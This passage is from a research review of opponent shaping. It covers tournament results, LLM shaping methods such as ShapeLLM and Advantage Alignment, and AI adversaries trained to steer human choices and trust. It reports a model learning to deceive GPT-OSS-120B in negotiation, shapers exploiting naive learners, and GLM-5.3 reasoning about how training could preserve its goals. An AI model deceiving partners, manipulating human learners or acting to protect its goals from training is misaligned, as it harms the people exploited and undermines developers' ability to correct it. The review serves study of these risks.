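| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| LOLA, fitted model | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.87 | – | – |
| POLA, fitted model | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.93 | – | – |
| M-FOS, from history | 0.29 | 0.75 | – | – | – | – |
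| Reciprocator | 0.16 | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| COALA-PG | 0.00 | – | – | – | – | – |

DUOS had the best overall mean, but only four entrants played all five games, and DUOS won only the prisoner's dilemma. That win did not depend on exploiting the naive learner, because DUOS still averages 1.93 points per round with the naive learner left out, ahead of LOLA with 1.83.

The rescaling can make small differences look large. In Chicken, the best and worst entrants were only 0.22 points per round apart. The results also depend on who takes part. Before SHAPER joined the Chicken tournament, DUOS came first and the naive learner fourth. Afterwards, DUOS dropped to third and the naive learner rose to second. SHAPER and M-FOS almost always went straight, so DUOS, which did not swerve, earned close to zero against them, while the naive learner swerved and got about 1 point per round.

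Differences in training opponents may explain some of DUOS's advantage. DUOS trained against copies of itself, naive learners, fixed strategies and specially trained exploiters, while SHAPER and M-FOS trained only against naive learners. The tournament therefore compares entire training methods and can't isolate the benefit of a learned update rule.

The Coin Game shows why a tournament cannot replace a direct test of shaping. The game has too many states for DUOS to adjust each one separately, so DUOS's rule could only multiply an ordinary policy-gradient step by a number between −1 and 1. This multiplier could differ across nine situations, defined by which coins the players had last taken. After training, every multiplier was between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS had become an ordinary policy-gradient learner and wasn't shaping anyone. Yet it earned 0.230 points per step against the naive PPO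 learner's −0.216, which on its own would have made DUOS look like a successful shaper.

### Return, margin and the opponent's share

In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS had the highest average return even though it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Against LOLA, it earned 2.58 and LOLA earned 2.76. Both did much better than M-FOS and SHAPER, which earned 1.42 and 1.35 against each other. In Stag Hunt, DUOS earned more than its opponent in all six pairings but came fifth overall. A player earns more than its opponent in that game only by hunting hare while the other hunts stag, which gives up the higher reward from hunting stag together.

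Rank can be misleading because an agent's return can rise while its rank falls. In the tournament without SHAPER, a rule trained on Chicken itself raised DUOS's average return from 1.81 to 2.11, mainly because it had learned to swerve when M-FOS went straight. But swerving also raised M-FOS's average from 1.60 to 2.31, and DUOS fell from first to third. The Chicken-trained rule is therefore the better choice for a designer who wants to maximise an agent's return, but not for one who cares only about outscoring rivals.

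Neither return nor margin shows whether the opponent benefited. The next table gives both players' average reward per round when each entrant played the prisoner's dilemma against the naive learner.

| Entrant | Entrant's reward | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| POLA | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| M-FOS, from history | 3.13 | 1.83 |
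| LOLA | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| COALA-PG | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| Reciprocator | 1.08 | 1.93 |

A player who always defects gets at least 1 point per round, so 1 is a useful benchmark for the naive learner. LOLA shared the gains from cooperation almost equally, while DUOS pushed the learner below 1. The learner also earned less than the 1.15 it got against DUOS's frozen policy, so DUOS's shaping harmed it.

Someone who measured only total reward would miss this harm and count the pairing as a success. DUOS and the naive learner together earned 4.86 points per round, more than twice the combined 2 points from mutual defection.

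Some of these results support the view that shaping leads selfish learners towards reciprocity. Khan and colleagues wrote in their ethics statement that shaping tended to produce more prosocial outcomes than naive learning in their grid games. The naive learners' gains from COALA-PG agents in CleanUp-lite also fit this view, as does LOLA's result against the naive learner. Other results suggest that a shaper takes whatever it can teach a weaker learner to give up. DUOS, M-FOS and POLA all left the naive learner close to or below the payoff from mutual defection.

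DUOS behaved in both ways. Two copies both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% of the final rounds, and copies from different training runs cooperated similarly. This is weaker evidence for self-interested reciprocity than it appears, because training rewarded each copy with the pair's average return. M-FOS agents trained together, each on its own reward, did slightly better in self-play, which is stronger evidence that selfish shapers can learn to cooperate.

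### Which results other researchers could reproduce

Before entering a method in the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce a result from its original paper. They wrote down almost all the criteria for success in advance. They reproduced LOLA's result closely, with pairs averaging −1.04 in the original version of the prisoner's dilemma, compared with the published −1.06. Their version of POLA's exact updates matched the released code almost perfectly.

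Lee and colleagues excluded two methods. LOQA reached its published policy in one of three runs with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, but its developers had not released code for the prisoner's dilemma experiment, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild it. A mistake in the rebuilt version or a detail missing from the paper could explain the failure. LOQA's failure is harder to explain this way, although three runs with each group of settings is a small sample.

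They let three other methods compete but flagged some of their results:

- SHAPER fell slightly short in the prisoner's dilemma, scoring 2.97 when the pass mark was 3.15.
- M-FOS did much better in the Coin Game than its paper had reported, so it may have been a stronger opponent than the original.
- Reciprocator failed all eight runs with the formula in its paper and passed all eight with its released code. Its Coin Game test was uninformative, because a control run with two naive learners also passed.

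COALA-PG had no released code either. The rebuilt version learned to exploit naive learners faster than the paper reported, but it failed to reproduce the experiment in which agents trained in a mixed group learn to cooperate with one another, scoring 0.035 against a pass mark of 0.5. Lee and colleagues therefore entered a version trained only against naive learners, which came last in the prisoner's dilemma. That result is weak evidence about agents trained in mixed groups.

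### Why mixed groups may learn to cooperate

The mixed-group result supports the most detailed explanation of how selfish shapers come to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues developed this explanation using memory-one strategies and exact gradients, so sampling noise could not affect the results.

A learning-aware agent, which optimises its return over many of its opponent's updates, learned to extort naive learners when trained against them, even when it started by always defecting. When two such extortioners were then trained against each other, both became cooperative. An extortioner makes cooperation its opponent's best reply, so each agent could raise its own return by cooperating more.

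Finally, they trained agents from scratch in groups. Groups that contained both naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection. In a mixed group, a learning-aware agent can get more reward by influencing what the naive agents learn than by always defecting. The other learning-aware agents then make extortion less rewarding than cooperation. Without naive agents, an agent gets no experience of its behaviour changing what others do later, so it doesn't learn to stop defecting.

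The batch example from the previous section can show why the proportion of naive learners matters. An agent that cooperated in the first round lost 1 point but gained 1.6 points in the second round if its opponent was a naive learner. Against an opponent that always defects, it would lose the 1 point and gain nothing. If m is the share of naive learners and the agent can't tell the two types apart, cooperating first is worth

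1.6m − 1

This is positive when m is above 62.5%. The threshold would be lower in a longer trial, where the learner's cooperation lasts for many rounds and the agent can stop cooperating with persistent defectors. The three-quarters share in the experiments with recurrent networks was above even the 62.5% threshold.

The explanation also accounts for why pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but did badly when they looked many steps ahead. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from the other agent's current policy. After a few simulated steps, that learner still resembles the real opponent, so the gradient reflects both the benefit of teaching and the need to deal with another shaper. After many steps, the simulated learner has changed so much that the gradient reflects only the incentive to extort.

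Meulemans and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they froze a policy from LOLA agents that had looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner, so the LOLA pairs had done badly because both agents tried to extort, not because they always defected. Second, they added a gradient measured against the opponent's current policy, which LOLA lacked according to the explanation. Pairs that looked many steps ahead then did better.

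M-FOS, SHAPER and the rebuilt COALA-PG had all learned to exploit naive learners. When they met each other in the tournament without further training of their networks, they earned only 1.18 to 1.42 points per round, not far above the payoff for mutual defection. In the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues, extortioners became cooperative only by continuing to train against each other.

The exact-gradient experiments isolate the mechanism well, but they cover only one simple game. The team that proposed the explanation also ran the neural-network experiments, and the only outside attempt to reproduce the mixed-group result failed.

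Wolfe and Plotkin offer another reason why diversity might help. In their populations of naive learners, slow learners sustained reciprocity. Variable learning rates also let cooperation recover after a disturbance, which they proved impossible when all rates are equal. A mixed group may therefore cooperate partly because some members stay reciprocal long enough to reward cooperation, without extortion. This can't explain the exact-gradient experiments in which two extortioners became cooperative, but it might contribute in larger groups.

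### Adaptation within a single game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found a way to avoid building naive learners into the training population. Their agents were recurrent networks that remembered every move in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. They played half their games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one player with randomly chosen probabilities, without being told which they faced.

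The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training methods. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. The other trained a network to predict the course of play and then favoured actions with better predicted returns. Neither method modelled the opponent's learning. Cooperation disappeared when the researchers either told the agents whom they faced or removed the random players.

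Weis and colleagues explain this by in-context learning, which means adapting to information received during a game without changing the network's parameters. They demonstrated the proposed steps separately:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed players. It learned to work out each opponent's strategy during the game and play a best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting the way it adapted.
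3. They trained two extortioners against each other, and both moved towards cooperation.

An agent can therefore act as a learner during a game and as a shaper across many games. Its ability to adapt makes it open to extortion, just as a naive learner's parameter updates do. Every learning agent in the mixed population plays both roles, so training no longer requires separate naive learners or long trials that span many opponent updates.

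The two control experiments are consistent with this account but also with a simpler one. Some random players reward cooperation, so an agent learns that cooperating can increase its own reward. If it can't tell random players from other learners, it may treat both the same way. Once it can tell them apart, it can cooperate only with the players that reward it and defect against the rest. The separate demonstration of extortion favours the authors' account, but it shows only that each step can happen, not that training in the mixed population depends on it.

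Cooperation was also less stable when the third step used A2C. Pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection, which the researchers attributed to unstable training. Meulemans and two other COALA-PG researchers also worked on this study, so it extends the earlier explanation but does not test it independently.

### More than two players

With only two players, an agent knows who caused any change in its reward, and its own behaviour is the main influence on what the other player learns. Both advantages weaken in a larger group. Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, tested LOLA and SHAPER in groups of three to five. They used four games in which every player repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect:

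- In the prisoner's dilemma, each cooperator loses 1 point and gives 2 points to every other player.
- In Snowdrift, players share the cost of clearing a blocked road, and everyone benefits even if only one player shovels.
- In Tragedy of the Commons, everyone receives 5 points if enough players cooperate, but each cooperator pays 3.
- In Stag Hunt, the hunt succeeds only if enough players join it, and those who stay out still share the catch.

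In most of these games, one shaper among naive learners raised the group's total reward, and SHAPER usually raised it more than LOLA did. The advantage over a group of naive learners shrank as the group grew. SHAPER had particular trouble in Stag Hunt and Tragedy of the Commons, where one player's cooperation is useless unless several others cooperate too.

Difficulty depended on more than the number of players. Tragedy of the Commons required three cooperators in both the four-player and five-player versions. If every player chooses at random, at least three cooperate 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% in a group of five. The larger group was therefore more likely to discover by chance that cooperating was beneficial.

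In each game, the shaper earned about as much as the naive learners or far more. It exploited them most heavily in the prisoner's dilemma and Snowdrift. When it could not exploit the others, it sometimes accepted a lower reward and cooperated to avoid an outcome that was bad for everyone. The shaper was maximising its own reward in every case, so whether the others gained depended largely on the structure of the game.

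The effect of adding more shapers depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, total reward was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When shapers were the majority, they exploited the few remaining naive learners so heavily that the total fell. In Snowdrift, more shapers raised the total, because the group needed only one player to shovel and the shapers became better at leaving the work to a naive learner. In Stag Hunt and Tragedy of the Commons, extra shapers generally did not help, except in a group of three with two shapers, where one shaper cooperated and the other defected.

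The shapers in these experiments had also trained together. Souly and colleagues evolved them in fixed groups, keeping the groups that did best and never mixing their members. Even with this shared training, the shapers often failed to coordinate when success required a majority. The experiments did not test groups of shapers that had trained separately.

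## Shaping between language models

The agents described so far were small networks, each trained from scratch on one game. A language model already has habits from earlier training, makes its moves by generating text, and may have billions of parameters, or weights. Further training changes these weights, and the changes carry over to every later conversation. Within one conversation the weights stay fixed, but the model still adapts to its context, the text so far. A shaper might therefore steer what another model learns in training or what it infers from its context.

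### Why the earlier methods do not transfer directly

LOLA's shaping term contains a matrix of mixed second derivatives, which would have 4 × 10¹⁸ entries for two models with 2 billion parameters each. Automatic differentiation avoids storing that matrix. But a LOLA agent would still need the other model's weights and would have to differentiate through a simulated update to them, using noisy samples of play.

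M-FOS avoids these derivatives, but in the matrix games one of its networks outputs the other's parameters. This works when the parameters are five probabilities but is impractical for a language model with billions of weights. SHAPER relies on a recurrent memory, which transformers, the architecture behind most language models, lack. A transformer can only use information from earlier episodes that is in its context.

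### How ShapeLLM works

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, an October 2025 preprint that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, introduced ShapeLLM, which writes SHAPER's memory into the prompt. Both players start as gemma-2-2b-it, an instruction-following model with about 2 billion parameters. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, known as LoRA adapters. A model moves by generating a single token, such as C or D. Any other token is illegal and scores one point below the worst outcome in the game.

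Each prompt states the payoffs and, after the first round, the previous round's outcome. The naive learner gets nothing else, but the shaper's prompt also lists how often each outcome has occurred during the trial, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The researchers used counts because a full transcript would get longer with every round. The counts omit the order of events, so the shaper can't tell from them whether its opponent has recently become more cooperative. But their total shows how far the trial has run, so the shaper can behave differently early and late.

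A trial works as follows:

1. The two models play five games in parallel, each lasting 20 rounds.
2. The naive learner updates its weights with PPO to raise its return per episode.
3. They repeat steps 1 and 2 until they have played five episodes.
4. The shaper updates its own weights with PPO to raise its total reward over the trial.

The shaper's objective adds up rewards within each parallel game, so it seems to leave out a move's effect on the other four games. Meulemans and colleagues identified this error in earlier methods.

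The long horizon also made training unstable. PPO's critic had to predict returns that ranged from a whole trial's reward to a single round's, and at first its errors outweighed the signal for improving play. Some agents learned to generate illegal tokens because this made their returns easier to predict. The researchers then gave the critic's errors much less weight.

### Results in five matrix games

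After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives average rewards per round. Shaper results come from five training runs per game, and the baselines from five or ten.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
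| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper prefers cooperation | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. The shaper therefore ended up defecting almost always against an opponent that almost always cooperated. It began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating almost entirely.

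In Chicken, naive learners settle into a pattern where one swerves and gets 1 point while the other goes straight and gets 3. Which player gets the better role varies from run to run, which is why the average is 2. The shaper started going straight early in training and took the better role every time. In matching pennies, the opponent became so predictable that the shaper won nearly every round. However, the researchers had cut the naive learner's learning rate tenfold in this game, to less than half the shaper's, because naive learners otherwise drifted into fixed play. Part of the shaper's advantage there may come from its opponent learning more slowly.

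Shaping helped both players in the other two games. In Stag Hunt, nine of ten naive pairs settled on hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag. In the altered prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3. It taught the naive learner to cooperate and did not exploit it, so the learner earned 2.86 points instead of 0.10. Giving the shaper the sum of both players' rewards did not have this effect. It moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the other player defects, because that outcome gives the players 4 points in total, compared with 2 for mutual defection.

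### How far the controls go

The shaper has more information than its opponent, and this alone might explain its success. To test this, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes, reset after each episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, the learner with the count earned 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, but that learner had also started with an advantage, because in 40% of the earliest rounds it happened to go straight while the other swerved. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the opponent's moves, the initial pattern reversed and the learner with the count earned only 1.00. A ShapeLLM agent earned 2.99 against an opponent with the same letters.

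That control rules out extra information within an episode as the explanation. It doesn't separate the effects of the shaper's longer memory from those of its longer objective, because the control learner had neither.

An untrained model's play depends on which letters stand for the actions. Gemma cooperated in the opening round 60% of the time when H meant cooperate and K meant defect, but only 12% of the time with I and X. Changing the letters therefore produced opponents with different starting habits, and shapers scored at least 3.95 against all of them in the prisoner's dilemma. Each opponent got a newly trained shaper, often with adjusted training settings, so these results bear on the method, not on how well one trained shaper plays against unfamiliar opponents. Presenting the payoffs as a table lowered the shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma to 3.50.

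A larger gap is that nobody tested a trained shaper on a fresh learner, or froze its final policy and trained a new learner against it, as Lee and colleagues did with DUOS. The players' policies were initialized once, at the start of training, and the evaluation used pairs that had trained together. The final scores also look fragile. An opponent earning 0.10 by cooperating could earn about 1 by defecting, so continued learning ought to reverse the exploitation. One possible reason it hadn't is that a policy that nearly always cooperates rarely tries defecting. In a version of the experiment that listed the moves in the opposite order, both models began by choosing the first action 99% of the time, and in some runs this did not change until the researchers added a bonus for exploration.

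The researchers suggest that deployed models that train on their interactions could be vulnerable to exploitation by agents with no access to them. The experiments show that the mechanism can work on a language model's weights, but under conditions that strongly favour the shaper. The opponent learned only from rounds against the shaper, could remember only one earlier outcome, and had only two possible moves. Any one person would have far less influence on a model that trains on conversations with many people. But free conversation would also give a shaper new ways to exert influence, so the matrix games can't show whether the danger is smaller or larger in practice.

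### Advantage Alignment in negotiation

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) builds on a different method, Advantage Alignment. This method changes only the advantages in an ordinary policy-gradient update, so it needs neither second derivatives nor a copy of the opponent. With or without the shaping term, a run took about 6 hours on one graphics processor in the prisoner's dilemma and about 48 hours in the most demanding game.

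Researchers first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own rewards while playing copies of themselves. The prisoner's dilemma prompts called the moves A and B so that the models would not recognise the game. All the models initially cooperated enough to earn more than the payoff for mutual defection, but under ordinary reinforcement learning their earnings drifted down to that level.

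In the most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players send one message each and then claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, each player gets a share in proportion to its claim. If both claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player. If they always let the winning hand take all ten, the average is 50. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reported their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins anyway. In a simpler game, Split No-Comm, the players send no messages and divide hats, books and balls whose values both can see.

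Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and changed Advantage Alignment in two main ways. First, because critics tend to work badly with language models, the team estimated advantages without one. They ran groups of games with identical random events and compared each game's return with the average of the others. These advantages average zero within a group, so any cooperation can't be explained by lagging critics, which Duque and colleagues suspected had nudged their climate agents towards cooperating. Second, the agent played half its games against older versions of itself.

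The table gives average points per round over eight runs, with the first-named player's score first. The greedy and cooperative players were fixed programs in Split No-Comm and trained models in Trust-and-Split.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment, itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
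| Always cooperative, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, always cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The agents cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy players. They also took advantage of partners that never retaliated. In Trust-and-Split, a cooperative model earned 37.1 against these agents but 49.9 with another cooperative model.

The averages include two failed runs out of eight in each negotiation game, which ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46 of a possible 50. The failed runs drifted away from the required output format as the probabilities used in training stopped matching those used to generate text. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output.

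Removing the shaping term made every run greedy in all three games, which is stronger evidence about the cause than ShapeLLM's controls provide. The term needs careful weighting because it multiplies the two players' advantages, so an agent that weights it too heavily can increase it by making its own advantages negative. Training also requires the other player's rewards, although the finished model doesn't need them.

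Piche and colleagues then froze the trained agents and trained new models against them, each maximising its own reward. The new models learned to cooperate and did not learn to earn more by exploiting the frozen agents. Like Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment with a frozen tit-for-tat agent, this shows that a fixed strategy can shape what another agent learns, here by steering a language model's weight updates. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either negotiation game.

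Three developers of Advantage Alignment worked on this study, so it is not an independent replication of the method that Lee and colleagues failed to reproduce. The team released its code.

### Influence within a context

In the same study, one model also influenced another through context alone. Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to gain at the larger one's expense in Trust-and-Split. When it held scissors and the larger model held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave a similar result.

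The smaller model had learned to write text that led the larger model to a false conclusion. The larger model's weights never changed, so its losses are not evidence that anyone shaped its training. The effect on it would end with the conversation, while a change to its weights would persist into conversations with other partners.

An experimenter can separate these two kinds of influence by freezing a model's weights, so that it can adapt only through its context, or by clearing its context between games, so that only what it learned in training carries over. ShapeLLM comes close to the second case because its naive learner saw just one past round.

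Weis and colleagues studied influence within a context more systematically, but in small recurrent networks. Their agents learned to exploit a frozen network that adapted during each game. Mutual cooperation was worth 1 point per round. Exploiters trained by the prediction-based method earned about 0.9, and those trained with A2C earned about 1.25. The exploiters that earned 0.9 still outscored their opponents, but they would have earned more from full cooperation. The researchers suspected that the A2C agents had found an irregular adversarial trick instead of a regular extortion strategy.

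They argue that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since these models already adapt in context and train on varied tasks. The evidence for this is only indirect, because it comes from networks with 128 hidden units playing a two-move game. The experiments also didn't include the social habits that language models start with or their ability to negotiate in words.

More capable language models may not do better against a sophisticated opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models against six classes of opponent, including one that models how another agent learns. Larger models and higher reasoning effort did not consistently improve payoffs against this last class, and further reinforcement learning had mixed results. Some comparisons involved different software and prompts, so they can't isolate the effect of model size.

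A model can also reason about updates to its own weights. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety lab Apollo Research, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally did so without prompting. It reasoned, for example, that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. It appeared to believe it was protecting the goals its developers intended, but the same reasoning could help a model preserve goals they did not want. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. This is not opponent shaping, because the model considered only updates to itself or its successor. The closest parallel in the earlier methods is Meta-MAPG's term for an agent's effect on its own later learning.

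## Training an AI system against a model of a human learner

A shaper that learns from experience needs an opponent it can restart thousands of times. People learn too slowly for this, and they remember earlier attempts. Researchers who want to steer human learning therefore train the system against a substitute:

1. They record people's choices in a task, along with the rewards and information that came before each choice.
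2. They fit a model that predicts each person's next choice from everything that person has seen and done so far.
3. They train a policy against the model.
4. They test the finished policy on new people.

A LOLA agent can fit a model of what its opponent currently does, but it assumes the rule by which the opponent learns. Here the learning rule itself has to come from the data. The researchers choose the model's parameters Θ to maximise

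Σₙ Σₜ log π(aₜ | everything person n has experienced before choice t; Θ)

where aₜ is the choice that person n made. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, used a recurrent network for this, because the usual formulas for human learning assume a particular rule and can miss strategies that people actually use. The fitted network's internal state, which changes with every choice and reward, stands for what the person has learned.

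### Steering choices, mistakes and trust

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained adversaries against such networks in three tasks. The adversaries used standard reinforcement learning and never differentiated through the network, but in two of the tasks they could read its internal state. When the adversary later faced a real person, the network ran alongside and used the person's actual choices to update its estimate of their state.

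| Task | People used to fit the model | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | 484 | 157 | They chose the adversary's target 70% of the time |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | They made 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 under random timing |
| Trust game | 232 | 209 (selfish adversary), 155 (fair adversary) | The selfish adversary earned more than one that repaid at random, and the fair one left a smaller gap between the players |

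In the first task, the adversary decided before each choice whether each option would give a reward. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each option, so it couldn't simply reward the target more often. But people saw only the result of the option they chose, so they didn't notice rewards on the one they passed over. The adversary started with a run of rewards on the target, made them less frequent once people were choosing it regularly, and used up the other option's rewards when the network predicted that people wouldn't choose it. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other option without success. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other option just after they had left it.

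The second task is weaker evidence of shaping. People had to press a key at a common signal and not press it at a rare one, which made up a tenth of the trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare signals and couldn't see how people responded. It moved more of the rare signals towards the end, when people made more mistakes anyway. A schedule like this can exploit tiredness or habit without changing what people learn.

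The trust game is the closest to the games in earlier sections. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could share some of them with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the shared amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. The selfish adversary made large repayments at first, which encouraged people to share more, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. M-FOS treated naive learners much the same way in the prisoner's dilemma. The fair adversary was trained by the same procedure to make total earnings as equal as possible. It used generous early repayments to raise investment to a level where an even split was achievable.

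### A rule written by hand

A fitted model isn't always necessary. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to find out whether quantitative models of choice steer people better than qualitative psychological principles. The task was again 100 choices between two options, with 25 rewards on each. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, each facing one algorithm.

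The winner was a rule with no fitted model and no training. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, based it on a guess that people like regularity for its own sake. The rule rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If the person tried the other option, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. The rule placed the other option's rewards where a person committed to the target would miss them, and left any remainder for the final trials.

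People chose the target 69.8% of the time, an effect of 1.16 standard deviations. Dezfouli and colleagues' trained adversary achieved almost the same result, but the two studies recruited different people, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues concluded that models of choice based only on learning from reward may be incomplete, since in such models a pattern has no value beyond the reward it brings.

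### Teaching as the goal

The same procedure can help people learn something they want to learn. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, had people steer a robot arm around four points on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam. The arm had a consistent bias in one direction, which people had to discover and correct for. The arm followed an equal mix of the person's command and the robot's, so the robot could influence what the person saw and therefore learned.

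The researchers represented a person's beliefs about the arm as a list of numbers, θ_H, and fitted a transformer that predicts how those numbers change with experience. The robot's reward at each step was

−‖θ_H − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

where θ* describes how the arm really behaves, u is the command the arm carried out and u_H is the person's command. The robot therefore gained by correcting the person's beliefs, but lost something whenever it overrode them.

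The researchers fitted the model of the person by passing gradients through it. The model assumes, as LOQA does, that people favour actions with higher values, and the researchers had to differentiate those values with respect to the person's beliefs. But the robot learned its policy by trial and error, using PPO on simulated interactions.

The team fitted the model to 12 people and tested the robot on 10 others. Each of the 10 tried one arm with teaching and another, biased in a different direction, without it. The robot began by exaggerating the bias, which made it easier to notice. With teaching, people's own commands were closer to the best possible ones (F(1, 19) = 12.9, p = 0.001). The sample is small, each attempt lasted about a minute, and the robot was still mixing in its own commands when the researchers took measurements. The experiment doesn't show whether people kept the skill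 afterwards.

Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to tutoring in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*. They used one language model to predict whether a student would answer correctly after each of several possible tutor replies. They combined these predictions with scores for good teaching practice and trained a language-model tutor to prefer the better replies. The tutor learned from comparisons between complete replies, without gradients through the simulated student. A correct next answer is a poor measure of learning, because a tutor can produce one by giving away the solution. The scores for teaching practice help guard against this.

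### Planners for groups of people

Several studies have trained a planner that distributes resources and so changes what a whole group learns to do. The planner that Balaguer and colleagues tested on 236 groups is a clear case of differentiating through learning, since its gradient ran through all ten updates of its simulated participants. However, each simulated participant was just a single number, the share of its money that it contributed, and the researchers didn't fit the participants to human data.

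*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) combined fitted models with gradients. In a similar common-fund game with unequal incomes, the researchers trained recurrent networks to imitate earlier players and then trained a planner to win the virtual players' votes against a rival planner. Contributions came in whole coins, so the planner couldn't simply differentiate through them. The researchers instead differentiated

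J + stop-gradient(J) × Σ log p(c)

where J is the expected number of votes and p(c) is the probability that a virtual player makes contribution c. The first part covers the planner's direct effect on payouts. The second covers how a change in payouts makes later contributions more or less likely. It does the same work as Meta-MAPG's sum over the opponent's log-probabilities, so it is a shaping term with a person's model in the opponent's place. A designer could remove it by stopping the gradient there.

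The trained planner rewarded people for what they gave relative to what they had, and returned little to those who gave less than about half of it. According to *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a review of this research, new groups of people preferred the planner to alternatives the researchers devised and to human referees' decisions.

The largest later study is Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. A planner hands out resources from a shared pool to four people, who each choose how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but if they keep too much, the pool runs out. The researchers fitted virtual players to 537 games and used policy gradients to train a planner to maximise the total amount that players kept over the whole game. Their description of the training is consistent with gradients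 either passing through the virtual players or not.

They then compared the planner with three fixed rules, using 40 new groups for each:

| Rule for sharing out the pool | Groups that reached round 40 with at least one active player | Groups that reached it with all four active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% |
| Half equal, half by past returns | 30% | 30% |
| In proportion to past returns | 60% | 0% |
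| Trained planner | 65% | about 36% |

The trained planner produced about 150% more for the players than the best fixed rule and divided the gains more evenly. When players returned nothing, it usually excluded them for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer. Proportional sharing never let such players back in, because they received nothing and so had nothing to return.

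Koster and colleagues also condensed the planner's behaviour into a formula. It gives each player a mixture of an equal share and a proportional one, and the weight on the equal share is (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool and 200 is its maximum. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same amount. The weight falls to about a third when the pool is 95% full, and to about a tenth at 90%. In a second experiment, the formula did about as well as the trained planner, so people could use the policy without the network.

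### How good the model of people has to be

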